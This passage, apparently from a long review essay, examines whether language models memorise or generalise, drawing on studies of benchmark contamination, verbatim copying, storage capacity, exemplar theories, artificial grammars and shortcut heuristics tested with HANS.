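Looser copies of test examples are harder to find. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, searched the published training data of the model Olmo 3 for "semantic duplicates", examples worded differently from a test item that still teach a model how to solve it. They found at least one duplicate for every problem in MBPP, a set of short programming tasks, and for 76% of the problems from the programming competition site CodeForces. No standard filter they tried removed more than 6.5% of the duplicates. They also found exact copies of about half the puzzles in a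 logic test called ZebraLogic, an error that Olmo's developers have since fixed.

Spiesberger and colleagues then measured the effect of semantic duplicates. They trained Olmo 3 on reworked versions of half the problems in MuSR, a reasoning test. Its accuracy rose from 66% to between 86% and 88% on the other half, which had no duplicates in the added training data. A lookup table would not have improved on those problems, so the model did generalise. But its score on a related test stayed about the same, so they call the generalisation "shallow". The evidence for that label is weak because Olmo 3 scored close to chance on the related test both before and after the training.

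### RAVEN and copying in generated text

Researchers can also look for copying in the text that models write. RAVEN, a set of measurements introduced in *How much do language models copy from their training data?*, compares generated text with the training data. Thomas McCoy and colleagues gave each model 1,000 openings from its test set and had it continue each for about 1,000 words. They counted a sequence of words as novel if it occurred neither in the training data nor earlier in the same text. For comparison, they applied the same test to the human text that originally followed each opening.

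Three of the models had trained on 103 million words of Wikipedia. Only 2–3% of the two-word sequences in their output were novel, compared with 6% in the human text. For three-word sequences, the figures were 17–22% and 31%. But most of the models' sequences of five or more words were novel, and sequences longer than six words were novel more often in the models' output than in the human text.

RAVEN also measures the novelty of sentence structure, represented as a tree of phrases without the words. Between 83% and 87% of the sentences from the Wikipedia models had a structure found in no training sentence, as did 82% of the human sentences. For GPT-2, which was trained on 7.7 billion words from the web, the figure was 67%, compared with 65% for human text from the same source. The human sentences came from the ordinary test sets, and most were new in structure as well as in wording, which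 supports the premise that held-out examples are new.

GPT-2 also invented words, such as "IKEA-ness" and "Brazilianisms". It formed 72 of 74 new plurals correctly and chose the right verb form for new plural nouns in 25 of 26 cases. Its mistakes included "SQLes" and "752th". It could not have copied the invented words whole from its training data, although it could have assembled them from familiar pieces.

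However, GPT-2 several times reproduced passages of more than 1,000 words from its training data. The 100-word sequences it copied had appeared in that data more than ten times on average, while a typical 100-word sequence appeared once. Lee and colleagues found that removing duplicates from the training data made a model copy about ten times less. Much verbatim copying therefore seems to come from repetition in the data.

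A more recent study, *Evaluating Whether LLMs Can Reliably Connect the DOTs?* (2026), had models fill in missing passages from public texts. Only 1,624 of about 1.28 million responses, or 0.13%, came close to reproducing the original passage. This comparison would not detect a passage copied from elsewhere. Neither study rules out the possibility that models join short stored phrases.

### Checking whether examples are new

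With a synthetic language such as SCAN, researchers generate all the data and train the network from random weights. They can easily use a program to check that no test command appears in the training data.

Checking whether test examples are new takes more work with an open corpus. *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (2026) searched samples of four public corpora for 13-word sequences from 303,139 test items. In nine of the twelve benchmarks, fewer than 0.3% of items matched. In an experiment on data selection, removing 161 matching items from a test of 36,934 changed the better method's lead only from 3.11 to 3.16 percentage points.

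*K2-Horizon* (2026), which presents a family of open models, scanned all their training data for items from 208 benchmarks and found matches in at most 0.026% of the documents in any part of the data. Even that small share could still include many test items, because a single document can contain an entire benchmark. The paper also acknowledges that its search does not find paraphrased or translated items.

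Companies that sell access to their models usually do not publish the training data, so outsiders cannot search it. McCoy and colleagues could search GPT-2's training text only because OpenAI gave it to them. They found that it contained the incorrect regular form, such as "becomed" or "teached", of each of the 92 basic irregular English verbs, so guessing what a model has not seen is risky.

Researchers without access to the training data must look for indirect signs that it contained the test questions. Reddy and Karmakar (2026), in *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, searched the web for test questions, reworded questions to see whether accuracy fell, and hid a wrong option to see whether a model could supply it. A positive result from these methods doesn't prove that a model trained on the questions, because a question can be on the web but not in the training data,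 rewording can make a question harder, and a model may guess the hidden option from the others. Some of their figures also look doubtful, such as an accuracy of 29% for the strong model DeepSeek-R1 on four-option questions.

Djiré, Barr and colleagues (*Learned or Memorized?*, 2026) made small changes to programming problems and measured how sharply the performance of eight models dropped. The drops were smaller on Defects4J, a collection of software bugs that many researchers suspect has leaked into training data, than on other bug-fixing tests. This suggests that the models were not relying on exact recall, but it does not show that Defects4J was absent from their training data. A large drop would have been ambiguous too, because a model may fail on a changed problem simply because it lacks the relevant knowledge.

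Spiesberger and colleagues recommend benchmarks whose creators keep adding new questions. A question first written after a model's training ended is very unlikely to have an exact copy in the training data, though the data may still contain a paraphrase.

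## Generalising from stored examples

Even when every test example is new, a model may use stored examples to answer it, as an exemplar model does. This is the main objection to the word "memorisation" in the argument. Someone who suspects that a language model works from memory can therefore accept its held-out score and barely change their view.

### Networks that learned random labels

Storage and generalisation can occur in the same network. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten categories. They then trained the same network designs again with every training label replaced by a random one, so that a picture of a frog might be labelled "truck".

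A small version of the Inception network learned its training labels perfectly, whether they were true or random. On new pictures, it was right 86% of the time after training on the true labels but only 10% of the time after training on the random ones, the same as guessing among ten categories. Training on random labels had made the network close to a pure memoriser, and it failed on new pictures, as expected if memorisation alone doesn't generalise.

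Both versions had the same design and size, so a network's ability to memorise its training data does not show that it has only memorised. Training accuracy does not show this either, because both versions scored 100%. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) treats it as an open puzzle for theories of learning that a network can fit its training data perfectly and still do well on new data.

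Zhang and colleagues also randomised only some of the labels. The networks still learned every training label, including the wrong ones, and their test accuracy fell gradually as the share of random labels rose. A single network therefore memorised the wrong labels and still used the pattern in the right ones to classify new images. These networks were image classifiers, so claims about language models need separate evidence.

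### How much a language model can store

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measured storage by training language models on text without any patterns. Each training sequence had 64 tokens drawn at random from a vocabulary of 2,048. A random choice among 2,048 tokens carries 11 bits of information, so a sequence carries 64 × 11 = 704 bits. No sequence helps to predict another, and anything a model knows about one must come from memorising it. If the trained model gives a sequence the probability *p*, the number of bits it has memorised is

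704 − log₂(1/*p*).

The total information stored about the random sequences rose as the training set grew, then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. A model with 6.86 million parameters stored about 25 million bits, enough for about 35,000 sequences.

Other estimates are lower. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites an earlier figure of 2 bits per parameter for made-up facts, and *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) found about 0.8 bits for random labels. Even at 3.6 bits, the 405 billion weights of Llama 3.1 405B would hold about 1.5 trillion bits, or a tenth of a bit for each of its 15 trillion training tokens. Even if each token took only one bit to store, the model could hold only a tenth of its training text.

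This estimate extrapolates far beyond the models trained on random sequences, which had at most 20 million parameters. It is evidence against the idea that a large language model stores everything it has read, but an exemplar model could still draw on a large amount of stored text, since a tenth of Llama's training text would be 1.5 trillion tokens.

Morris and colleagues then trained models on deduplicated web text. They gave each model the first 32 tokens of a 64-token passage and checked whether it produced the rest exactly. Models with very small training sets completed every training passage. With larger training sets, the rate fell but stayed above zero, settling at almost the same rate as for passages the model had never seen. Some passages are so predictable that a model can complete them word for word without having stored them, so an exact match with the training data does not prove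 memorisation.

### New questions about facts learned by rote

A model can also store a fact in one form and then use it in another. In *Rote Learning Considered Useful*, Wu, Das and colleagues (2026) invented 100 pairs of names for each of five relations, such as a person and their mother. They first trained language models to repeat each pair with a meaningless marker between the names. The models learned to produce "Cody Ross" after "Gene Finley" and the marker, but not what the marker stood for. The researchers then trained the models on ordinary questions about some of the pairs, such as "Who is Gene Finley's mother?"

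After 20 rounds of rote learning, Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model, answered 36% of the test questions correctly. One round of training on 50 pairs per relation, using a single wording of the question, raised this to 76% on ten other wordings. More thorough memorisation led to better generalisation. For the book-author relation, accuracy on new wordings rose from 35% when the model had first gone through the pairs three times to 98% when it had gone through them ten times.

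The model must have stored the fact that Angela Becker's mother is Lisa Medina. To answer a question in a new wording, it combined that fact with a more general link between the marker and the many ways of asking about mothers. A high score on such questions shows that the model is not just a lookup table, though the score is still largely a result of memorisation.

### Why the amount of data matters

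Favero, Sclocchi and Wyart (2025), in *Bigger Isn't Always Memorizing*, used an artificial grammar to study when a network copies and when it generalises. They trained diffusion models, which start with random noise and remove it step by step until a complete string is left. (Most language models instead write one token after another.)

The grammar produces strings of eight symbols in three stages. A starting symbol turns into two symbols, each of those into two more, and each of the resulting four into two visible symbols. There are 16 symbols at every stage, and each can turn into any of four pairs. Since a string involves seven such choices, the grammar allows

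16 × 4⁷ = 262,144

different strings. Earlier theoretical work predicts that a network needs roughly 16 × 4⁴ = 4,096 of them to learn all the rules.

The experiment's results matched this prediction. With 256 or 1,024 training strings, the model began to produce grammatical strings only when it began to copy its training data. With 4,096 or 16,384, it first produced strings that were not in the training data, fewer than 15% of which broke a rule, and started copying later. The model had hundreds of millions of parameters in every case, so limited capacity does not explain why it generalised.

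A table of fragments would not explain the low error rate. The grammar allows 1,024 different half-strings of four symbols, and 4,096 training strings contain each of them several times on average. But only a quarter of the possible pairs of half-strings are grammatical, so a model that stored every half and joined them at random would break a rule in 75% of its strings. To do better, it would have to encode which kinds of half can be paired.

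The threshold of 4,096 is specific to this grammar. For a grammar with five stages, the theory put the threshold at about 10,000 strings. Favero and colleagues trained a model on 1,024 strings, and it learned the rules for neighbouring symbols but not those that hold the whole string together, which its output followed only when it copied training strings. The time before copying begins grows in proportion to the size of the training set, so even a model with enough data will copy if it is trained for long enough.

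These were diffusion models, whereas Wang, Jenkins and Wonnacott (2026) studied models that predict the next token. In *Generalization and Memorization along the Learning Trajectory of Neural Language Models*, they trained three small transformers, the type of network used in most current language models, on an artificial language. The language has 60 words in six groups of ten, called A, B, C, D, E and U. Every sentence has one word from each of A to E in that order, with a U word at the beginning or the end. The training data contained 50,000 of the 100,000 possible sequences from A to E.

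A model that knows nothing needs 35.4 bits to encode a sentence. One that knows the grammar but not which sentences were in the training data needs

log₂(2 × 10⁶) ≈ 20.9 bits.

Early in training, all three transformers approached 20.9 bits on training and unseen sentences at the same time. Later, the two larger ones improved on the training sentences and got worse on the unseen ones, while the smallest stayed near 20.9 on both.

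The storage estimate from Morris and colleagues explains this difference well. Storing which half of the 100,000 sequences were in the training data takes about 100,000 bits. The three transformers have roughly 1,900, 29,000 and 208,000 parameters, calculated from their dimensions, so at 3.6 bits per parameter they could store about 7,000, 106,000 and 750,000 bits. The smallest therefore had far too little capacity, the middle one had barely enough, and the largest had plenty. The largest also showed the biggest gap between training and unseen sentences.

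Morris and colleagues write that models memorise until their capacity is full and only then begin to generalise, while Wang, Jenkins and Wonnacott find generalisation from the start. They could both be right, because the first result comes from comparing training sets of different sizes after long training, and the second from following a model through training on one set. A model with spare capacity could generalise early and lose that ability by the end of long training. But the transformer results rule out the view that a network must fill up with examples before it can generalise at all.

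These results are weaker evidence that the model has formed grammatical categories. A table of neighbouring words would be enough to do better than chance on the unseen sentences, although Wang, Jenkins and Wonnacott say that a model must form categories to do so. The language allows only 600 pairs of neighbours, and each pair occurs thousands of times in the training data. A program that picked each word according to the one before it would reach exactly 20.9 bits.

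In *Understanding the Interplay between Memorization and Learning in Large Language Models*, Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2025) ran similar experiments with artificial grammars on 18 larger models, with 0.5 to 13 billion parameters. By the time a model did best on unseen strings, it had already memorised some training strings. They count a string as memorised when the model predicts it better than a model trained without it ever could.

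Other definitions of memorisation give different answers. In one run, Ghosh and colleagues followed three strings that occurred with different frequencies. The model memorised the most frequent string first if memorising means predicting a string with high confidence, but the rarest first if it means predicting the string better than a model that never saw it. The rarest came first in the second case because a frequent string has more in common with the rest of the data and is easier for a model to predict without having seen it.

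Small experimental models go through their data many times, and the transformers on the six-group language made 128 passes. Developers of large language models often stop after one or two, as Wu and colleagues note, so there should be less time for the copying seen late in these experiments. The exception is text that occurs many times in the training data, as the studies of duplicated web pages found.

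### Predicting the next word from stored text

The simplest way to predict from stored text is to count. An *n*-gram model counts which words followed the last few words in the training data. A 5-gram model uses the last four words. If that four-word sequence never occurred in the training data, the model can "back off" to the last three words, then two, until it finds a match.

Liu, Min and colleagues (2024), in *Infini-gram*, removed the limit on length. Their program looks for the longest ending of the text so far that occurs anywhere in its database, and predicts from the words that followed it there. Suppose the database contains only the three sentences used earlier: "The key is on the table", "The keys are on the table" and "The door to the cabinet is open". Given "The keys to the cabinet", the program proceeds as follows:

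1. It searches for "The keys to the cabinet" and finds nothing.
2. It drops the first word, searches for "keys to the cabinet" and again finds nothing.
3. It searches for "to the cabinet" and finds it in the third sentence.
4. It predicts "is", the word that followed, which is wrong here.

The program does much better than this example suggests when its database holds 360 billion tokens. Liu and colleagues tested it on documents from many sources, after removing overlapping documents from the database. It gave the actual next token a probability above one half in 47% of cases, compared with 29% for a 5-gram model. When it found a match of at least 15 tokens, it was right more than 75% of the time. It was good at finishing long words and common phrases, such as "born in", but poor at recalling facts.

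A program without grammar can predict nearly half the tokens in new text. It does far better than a lookup table of complete texts, even though it stores no whole test document. A language model's overall accuracy at predicting the next word is therefore weak evidence that it has learned grammar. Cases such as verbs separated from their subjects are more informative, because the longest match is often misleading there.

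Neural language models do not seem to do quite the same thing. When Liu and colleagues mixed the program's predictions with those of neural models, perplexity fell by up to 73%. If the neural models already made full use of the same exact matches, adding the program's predictions should have helped much less. But part of the gain may come from text in the database that the neural models had not trained on.

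A nearest-neighbour language model replaces exact matching with a measure of similarity. *You can't pick your neighbors, or can you?* (2022) explains how its database works. A sentence of *n* words gives *n* − 1 entries, each pairing the words up to some point with the word that came next. In the original design, from *Generalization through Memorization* (2019), a trained language model turns the words in each entry into a vector, a list of numbers that can be treated as a point in space. To predict the next word, the system turns the new text into a vector as well, finds the nearest stored vectors and gives more weight to the closer ones. It then combines the result with the language model's own prediction:

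*p* = *λ* *p*(neighbours) + (1 − *λ*) *p*(model).

For example, if the neighbours give "are" a probability of 0.8, the model gives it 0.6 and *λ* is 0.25, the combined probability is 0.2 + 0.45 = 0.65. This system stores examples from its training data and uses them to predict every word, but it can still continue sentences that are not in that data.

### Exemplar theories of language

Psychologists proposed similar mechanisms for people long before these systems existed. Exemplar theories hold that a category is a collection of remembered instances. Houghton and Kapatsinski (2026) explain in *Exemplars in Disguise* that, on this view, people judge a robin more birdlike than a chicken because it resembles more of the birds they remember, and they need no abstract definition of a bird to do so.

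In *Against stored abstractions* (2020), the psychologist Ben Ambridge defended a radical exemplar theory of language, arguing that even sentence patterns that look abstract come from analogies with stored sentences. In a reply to commentators later that year, Ambridge moved to a position that the reply's title calls "abstractions made of exemplars". Houghton and Kapatsinski class this with the hybrid theories, in which people form abstractions but build them out of instances. Kyle Mahowald and colleagues titled their commentary *What counts as an exemplar model, anyway?*, and the same question arises for neural networks.

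Ambridge has also suggested that language models fit an exemplar theory, because they have enough parameters to memorise their training data. Jian and Manning (2026), in *Humans and transformer LMs*, answer that a model's capacity to memorise does not show that it learns that way, and that researchers have to test whether it does. The random-label experiments support this, since the same network behaved like a memoriser with random labels but not with true ones.

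One such test used English nouns formed from adjectives with *-ness* or *-ity*. Adjectives in *-ish* regularly take *-ness*, as in "selfishness", but those in *-ive* vary, as in "effectiveness" and "sensitivity". In *Derivational morphology reveals analogical generalization in large language models*, Valentin Hofmann and colleagues (2025) gave invented adjectives to GPT-J, an open language model. They compared its choices of suffix with those of a rule-based model and an exemplar model, both fitted to GPT-J's training data.

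The two models explained GPT-J's choices equally well for the regular types of adjective, but the exemplar model did much better for the variable ones. GPT-J was also sensitive to how often individual words occurred, even in the regular types. It must have generalised, because the adjectives were new, and it seems to have done so by analogy. This is good evidence of analogy in one part of English where speakers have no firm rule, but it does not show that GPT-J handles verb agreement in the same way.

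### Tasks that depend on frequency

If a model relies on stored text, its answers should follow the frequencies in its training data. Wang, Antoniades and colleagues tested this in *Generalization v.s. Memorization* (2024) on the Pythia models, whose training data are public. For each task, they collected pairs of phrases with related meanings, one from a question and one from its answer. They counted how often each pair occurred in the same training document and compared the counts with the probabilities the models gave to the answers.

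The link with training frequency was strongest for TriviaQA's trivia questions. It was weaker for MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, and was not statistically significant for translation. Larger models did better on all these tasks, but they followed the training frequencies more closely only on trivia.

This suggests that stored associations matter a great deal for facts and much less for translation. Frequency is an imperfect sign of storage, though, because a model that learns rules also benefits from seeing more examples of them. Wang, Antoniades and colleagues accept that better performance on common material could come from either stored examples or learned rules, so they also compare the probabilities. Even a close match would not show that a model had stored particular documents, because it could have learned just which answers are common.

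### Verb classes in GPT-2

Another approach is to watch what a model learns first. Jian and Manning studied saved copies of GPT-2 small from different points in its training, looking at classes of verbs that take different kinds of noun. People give or sell things to the *public* or the *family*, for example, but they go or walk to the *airport*. If GPT-2 learned from individual examples, it should learn which nouns go with "give" and which go with "sell" before treating the two verbs as a class. If it learned abstractions first, it should learn the class before the differences between its verbs.

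Jian and Manning averaged GPT-2's next-word predictions for each verb over many sentences and measured how far apart the averages were for each pair of verbs. The predictions for 35 verbs of giving separated from those for 36 verbs of motion about 50 training steps before the predictions for verbs in the same class began to differ from one another. In a second comparison, between verbs like "meet" and verbs like "spray", differences between the classes and within them appeared at the same time. Jian and Manning concluded that GPT-2 learns abstractions first. As a check, they built a simple memoriser that counted the words near each verb, and it learned about individual verbs first.

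Houghton and Kapatsinski objected that a memoriser can produce either order. They simulated learners with classes of 35 and 36 verbs and a vocabulary of 1,000 words. Each verb had 50 preferred words, some of which it shared with the rest of its class. Nothing the learners learned about one verb affected another.

The first learner has no random noise. It begins by giving all words the same probability and moves smoothly towards each verb's true distribution:

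estimate = (1 − *α*) × 1/1000 + *α* × true probability,

where *α* rises from 0 to 1 during learning. The class difference came first in 85% of 5,400 runs and the individual differences in 12%. In the remaining 3%, at least one of the two never appeared clearly enough to be placed in order.

The result depends on how the two differences are measured. A class counts as detected when verbs are closer to their own class than to the other class, however small the distances are. Individual differences count as detected only when the average distance within a class passes a fixed value. As the estimates move away from their common starting point, verbs of the same class are closer together from the beginning because they share preferred words, while the distances within a class take longer to reach the fixed value.

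The second learner counts words as it meets them. After *n* observations of a verb, its estimate for a word is

(count + *k*) / (*n* + 1000*k*),

where *k* is a number that makes the learner more or less cautious. With a small *k*, a few early observations change the estimate a lot. The table gives the share of runs with each order. In the remaining runs, the two differences appeared together or the test could not order them.

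| Value of *k* | Class difference first | Individual differences first |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0% | 99% |
| 0.1 | 0% | 98% |
| 0.5 | 40% | 41% |
| 1 | 70% | 17% |

Changing *k* reversed the order, although the learner stored the same observations each time. Jian and Manning had used only one value, 0.5, in their counting model. The values are not directly comparable, because the effect of *k* depends on vocabulary size. The order in which GPT-2 learned the two differences is therefore poor evidence that it learned abstractions first.

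The simulations do not show that GPT-2 is a memoriser, and Houghton and Kapatsinski say so. The simulations also do not weaken the argument from held-out success. Suppose the second learner has never seen "grant" with the noun "orphanage". The count is zero, so the estimate is *k*/(*n* + 1000*k*), the same as for any other word it has not seen with "grant", however often "orphanage" has followed "give" and "donate". Such a learner could only guess between two nouns that were both new to a verb. Success on unseen combinations of verb and noun would therefore be evidence against a model being this kind of learner, even though the order of learning is not.

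### Abstraction in the similarity measure

A defender of abstraction can reply that an exemplar model needs some way to decide which examples are similar, and that the grammar may be in how it does this. For example, the nearest-neighbour language model compares vectors produced by a trained neural network, so whatever the network has learned about grammar can affect which neighbours the model finds. Ordinary language models compare vectors too. *Why do Nearest Neighbor Language Models Work?* (2023) points out that they choose the next word by comparing a vector for the text so far with a vector for every word in the vocabulary. A model that works by similarity may therefore have learned a grammar or may not.

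One way to test the reply is to keep the measure and replace the stored examples. If the answers stay right, the knowledge behind them must be in the measure. The table below shows this test for the verb problem. The first two columns of answers use the three sentences about keys and the cabinet, and the last two use only "The dog is asleep" and "The dogs are asleep".

| What the measure compares | "The keys to the cabinet ___" | "Next to the cabinet the keys ___" | First beginning, dog sentences | Second beginning, dog sentences |
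|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of shared words | is (wrong) | is (wrong) | guess | guess |
| Longest matching ending | is (wrong) | are | guess | guess |
| Singular or plural first noun | are | is (wrong) | are | is (wrong) |
| Singular or plural subject | are | are | are | are |

The first two measures depend on which sentences are in memory, and they give no basis for choosing a verb form when a new sentence shares no useful words with those sentences. The other two give the same answers with either set. They need only one singular and one plural example, to record which verb form goes with which number. The measure based on the first noun contains a shortcut, while the one based on the subject contains nearly the whole agreement rule, including the hard part, finding the subject.

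The reply does not work against *Infini-gram*, whose similarity measure is exact matching and contains no grammar. It is much stronger against an exemplar model that learns its similarity measure in training, because that measure can reflect what the words have in common.

An experiment by Wang, Jenkins and Wonnacott comes close to testing this in a neural network. In their second artificial language, words from group M always come before words from group N, and words from group P before words from group Q. They averaged the vectors of the M words and those of the P words, then fed the network points on the line between the two averages. None of these points belonged to a word, so the network could not have stored an example for them. After a few hundred training steps, the network's vector space had come to reflect the two groups. It predicted N words for points near the M average and Q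 words for points near the P average, with a smooth change in between.

The largest of the three networks later lost this structure. After very long training, it still gave N words a high probability after real M words, but gave them a low probability at the M average. Its measure of similarity had worked for the whole group, but later worked only near the words it had seen. A network can therefore stop generalising by category during training, even while its answers for familiar words remain good.

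Houghton and Kapatsinski doubt that exemplars and abstractions are separate in a neural network. What a network learns about "give" includes what "give" shares with "sell", so its knowledge of the verb already contains its knowledge of the class. Exemplars and rules are also hard to separate in the verb problem. An exemplar model that compares sentences by whether their subjects are singular or plural gives the same answers as the agreement rule whenever it has one singular and one plural example, so test scores could not be used to distinguish the model from the rule.

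## Whether shallow heuristics can explain the same success

A stronger claim is that success on tens of thousands of varied examples also rules out shallow heuristics. The argument for it resembles the one against the lookup table:

1. Every shallow heuristic gives wrong answers to some questions.
2. A test with tens of thousands of varied questions includes many of those.
3. The model rarely answers a test question wrongly.
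4. Therefore the model does not rely on shallow heuristics alone.

A heuristic may be right about almost all new examples, so a claim that it rarely fails should say how often it fails. The agreement network of Linzen and colleagues made about 10,000 errors on its 1.21 million test problems. A heuristic that failed on one problem in a thousand would have made 1,210 errors, only about an eighth of that total, so the network could have used it on every problem.

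### Correlations that survive a random split

Linzen (2020) argues in *How Can We Accelerate Progress Towards Human-like Linguistic Generalization?* that if researchers split a dataset at random, "any correlation observed in the training set will hold approximately for the test set". A shortcut that works in training will therefore work in the test, so even a large, varied test may not expose a heuristic's failures.

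Linzen's example is natural language inference, in which a model reads two sentences and decides whether the first entails the second (guarantees that it is true), contradicts it or does neither. To build a dataset, researchers pay people online to write second sentences of each kind. To write a contradiction, people often just add "not", turning "The man is sleeping" into "The man is not sleeping". A network can then learn to answer "contradiction" whenever the second sentence contains "not". That answer is wrong for "The man is awake" followed by "The man is not sleeping", but such pairs are uncommon in both the training and the test data.

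If 80% of the sentence pairs with "not" in the second sentence are contradictions, a shortcut that labels every such pair a contradiction will be right about 80% of the time, whether the test contains 1,000 of these pairs or 100,000.

Varied examples help rule out a shortcut only if the variation affects that shortcut. MNLI, a widely used inference dataset, covers ten genres of English, but online workers wrote the second sentences for all of them. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, trained a simple classifier on the words and word pairs in these second sentences. It chose the right relation for 54% of new sentence pairs without seeing the first sentence, compared with about 33% for guessing.

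Linzen recommends that experts write test sets which heuristics cannot easily solve, and that researchers report scores separately for each linguistic phenomenon.

### HANS

Linzen's objection shows that a shortcut could produce a high score. *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) introduced a test called HANS to find out whether networks actually use one. The test is built around three heuristics, each a special case of the one above it in the table.

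| Heuristic | Answers "entailed" if the second sentence | Pair for which this is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | uses only words from the first | "The doctor was paid by the actor" / "The doctor paid the actor" |
| Subsequence | is an unbroken stretch of the first | "The doctor near the actor danced" / "The actor danced" |
| Constituent | is a complete grammatical unit of the first | "If the artist slept, the actor ran" / "The artist slept" |

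Training on MNLI rewards shallow heuristics. Of its 392,702 training pairs, 2,158 support the lexical-overlap heuristic and 261 contradict it, so the heuristic is right in 89% of the cases where it applies. In 133 of the 261 exceptions, the first sentence contains a negation that the second lacks, as in "I don't care" and "I care", and a network could learn a separate shortcut for those.

For each heuristic, McCoy and colleagues wrote five templates in which it gives the right answer and five in which it gives the wrong one. They used a program to fill each template in 1,000 ways, producing 30,000 pairs. They chose nouns and verbs that combine plausibly in any order, so a network could not succeed by rejecting absurd sentences such as "The book read the student".

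They then trained four networks on MNLI and tested them on HANS, where guessing would score 50%. DA ignores word order, ESIM processes words in sequence, and SPINN receives a grammatical analysis of each sentence. BERT is a transformer already trained on a large amount of general text. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Network | MNLI | HANS, heuristic right | HANS, overlap wrong | HANS, subsequence wrong | HANS, constituent wrong |
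|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DA | 72 | 97–100 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| ESIM | 77 | 98–100 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| SPINN | 67 | 93–96 | 2 | 6 | 11 |
| BERT | 84 | 95–99 | 16 | 4 | 16 |

BERT scored 0% on pairs that swap subject and object, such as "The doctor visited the lawyer" and "The lawyer visited the doctor". Online workers got 76% of a sample of HANS right, and three linguists got 97%. The workers were about equally accurate whether or not the heuristics gave the right answer, so the heuristics probably didn't cause their mistakes.

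These results are good evidence that BERT used a shortcut on such pairs, but the shortcut doesn't explain most of its score on MNLI, because the strict form of the lexical-overlap heuristic applies to only 0.6% of the training pairs. BERT must have used something else for the rest, either better rules or other shortcuts.

BERT could also learn the distinctions in HANS. After McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 similar pairs to the training data, it scored nearly 100% on every part of the test. When they left some kinds of pair out of the added data and tested BERT on those, it got all the subject–object swaps right but wrongly rejected every valid inference from a passive sentence.

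### One hundred runs of BERT

A network with a high score on MNLI might still have learned good rules, if only some networks with that score use shortcuts. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) found something close to this when they trained BERT on MNLI 100 times for *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*. The runs all started with the same general language training and differed only in the order of the MNLI examples and the starting weights of the final layer, which chooses the answer.

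All 100 runs scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on MNLI's development set, which was not used in training. Their accuracy ranged from 0% to 66% on subject–object swaps, and from 4% to 76% on pairs such as "The judge behind the manager saw the doctors" and "The doctors saw the manager".

The runs also gave mostly the same answers to individual MNLI questions. Of the 9,815 pairs in the development set, 6,526 were right in every run and 526 were wrong in every run. On average, two runs agreed on 93% of the pairs. These answers alone gave little reason to expect such different results on HANS.

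McCoy and colleagues suggest that training can end in many different solutions that fit MNLI equally well, and that chance decides between them. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes later work that supports this. The runs that did better on lexical overlap and those that did worse lay in separate "basins", regions of possible weights where the training error is low. Even the better runs were far from reliable, so the two groups differed in how heavily they depended on word overlap.

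### Later models

BERT dates from 2018, so its results are weak evidence about current models. *UNMASK* (2026) trained it on MNLI again, and it scored 85% on MNLI but about 10% on the HANS pairs where lexical overlap misleads. A method for finding and counteracting shortcuts raised its score on those pairs to 54%.

*Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?* (Yuan, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) tested larger models, with no special training on MNLI, on HANS pairs. The table shows their accuracy on pairs where the heuristics give the wrong answer, with BERT's original results for comparison. "Three examples" means the prompt included three solved MNLI questions.

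| Model | Overlap wrong | Subsequence wrong | Constituent wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 16 | 4 | 16 |
| Llama 2 70B, no examples | 41 | 54 | 35 |
| Llama 2 70B, three examples | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| GPT-4, no examples | 100 | 74 | 80 |
| GPT-4, three examples | 99 | 71 | 92 |

GPT-4 clearly did not follow the lexical-overlap heuristic. With three examples, Llama 2 answered "entailed" to almost every HANS pair, though it did not do so on MNLI.

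*When Does Meaning Backfire?* (Min, Yang and Wein, 2025) reports that GPT-4o scored 91% on MNLI and 82% on HANS, compared with 84% and 52% for BERT. Small models can still do badly on HANS. Gemma 3 1B, which has about a billion parameters, scored 52% in *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026).

HANS has been public since 2019, so newer models could have trained on it. Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues (2024), in *Lost in Inference*, searched the training data of two models they had built and found almost no overlap with HANS. They also found that larger Llama 3.1 and Mistral models did better on inference tests, and that scores rose with more examples in the prompt.

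Talman and Chatzikyriakidis avoided the problem by creating new questions. They took sentences from Wikipedia pages written after 1 September 2026 and had two language models write second sentences to pair with them. Volunteers then checked the answers. In 168 of the pairs, the second sentence imitated the style of MNLI. In another 148, it avoided the best-known cues, such as negation in contradictions. They tested eight models, including DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Grok 4.7. The models got 98–100% of the MNLI-style pairs right and 93–98% of the pairs without those cues.

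The researchers then deleted all the nouns and measured how much of its advantage over guessing each model kept. For example, a model that falls from 98% to about 66% keeps half of its advantage over a guesser at 33%. The models kept 50–75% on the MNLI-style pairs and 37–57% on the others. When the researchers instead kept only nouns and verbs, which removed words such as "not", the order reversed. The models kept 42–59% on the MNLI-style pairs and 62–74% on the others. (They did not run this second test on Grok.)

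So current models use negation cues when a question contains them, but can also answer well without them. An ordinary benchmark score doesn't separate the two abilities. The questions without negation cues may contain other cues, such as shared words, so this experiment rules out only the cues its designers knew about.

Syllogisms offer a stricter test because their validity depends on form alone. In *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives* (2025), Gemini 2.5 Flash judged validity correctly 99.6% of the time. Its answers matched whether the conclusion was believable only 52% of the time, so it was not simply accepting conclusions that sounded true. Qwen3-Next 80B Thinking recognised only 43% of the valid syllogisms.

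### How many questions expose a heuristic

Let *d* be the share of a distribution on which a heuristic and the correct rule give different answers. A random test of *n* questions contains *nd* such questions on average, and the probability that it contains none is

(1 − *d*)ⁿ.

| *d* | Heuristic's accuracy | Average number in 10,000 | Chance of none in 10,000 | Average number in 50,000 | Chance of none in 50,000 |
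|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 99.9% | 10 | 0.005% | 50 | almost zero |
| 1 in 10,000 | 99.99% | 1 | 37% | 5 | 0.7% |
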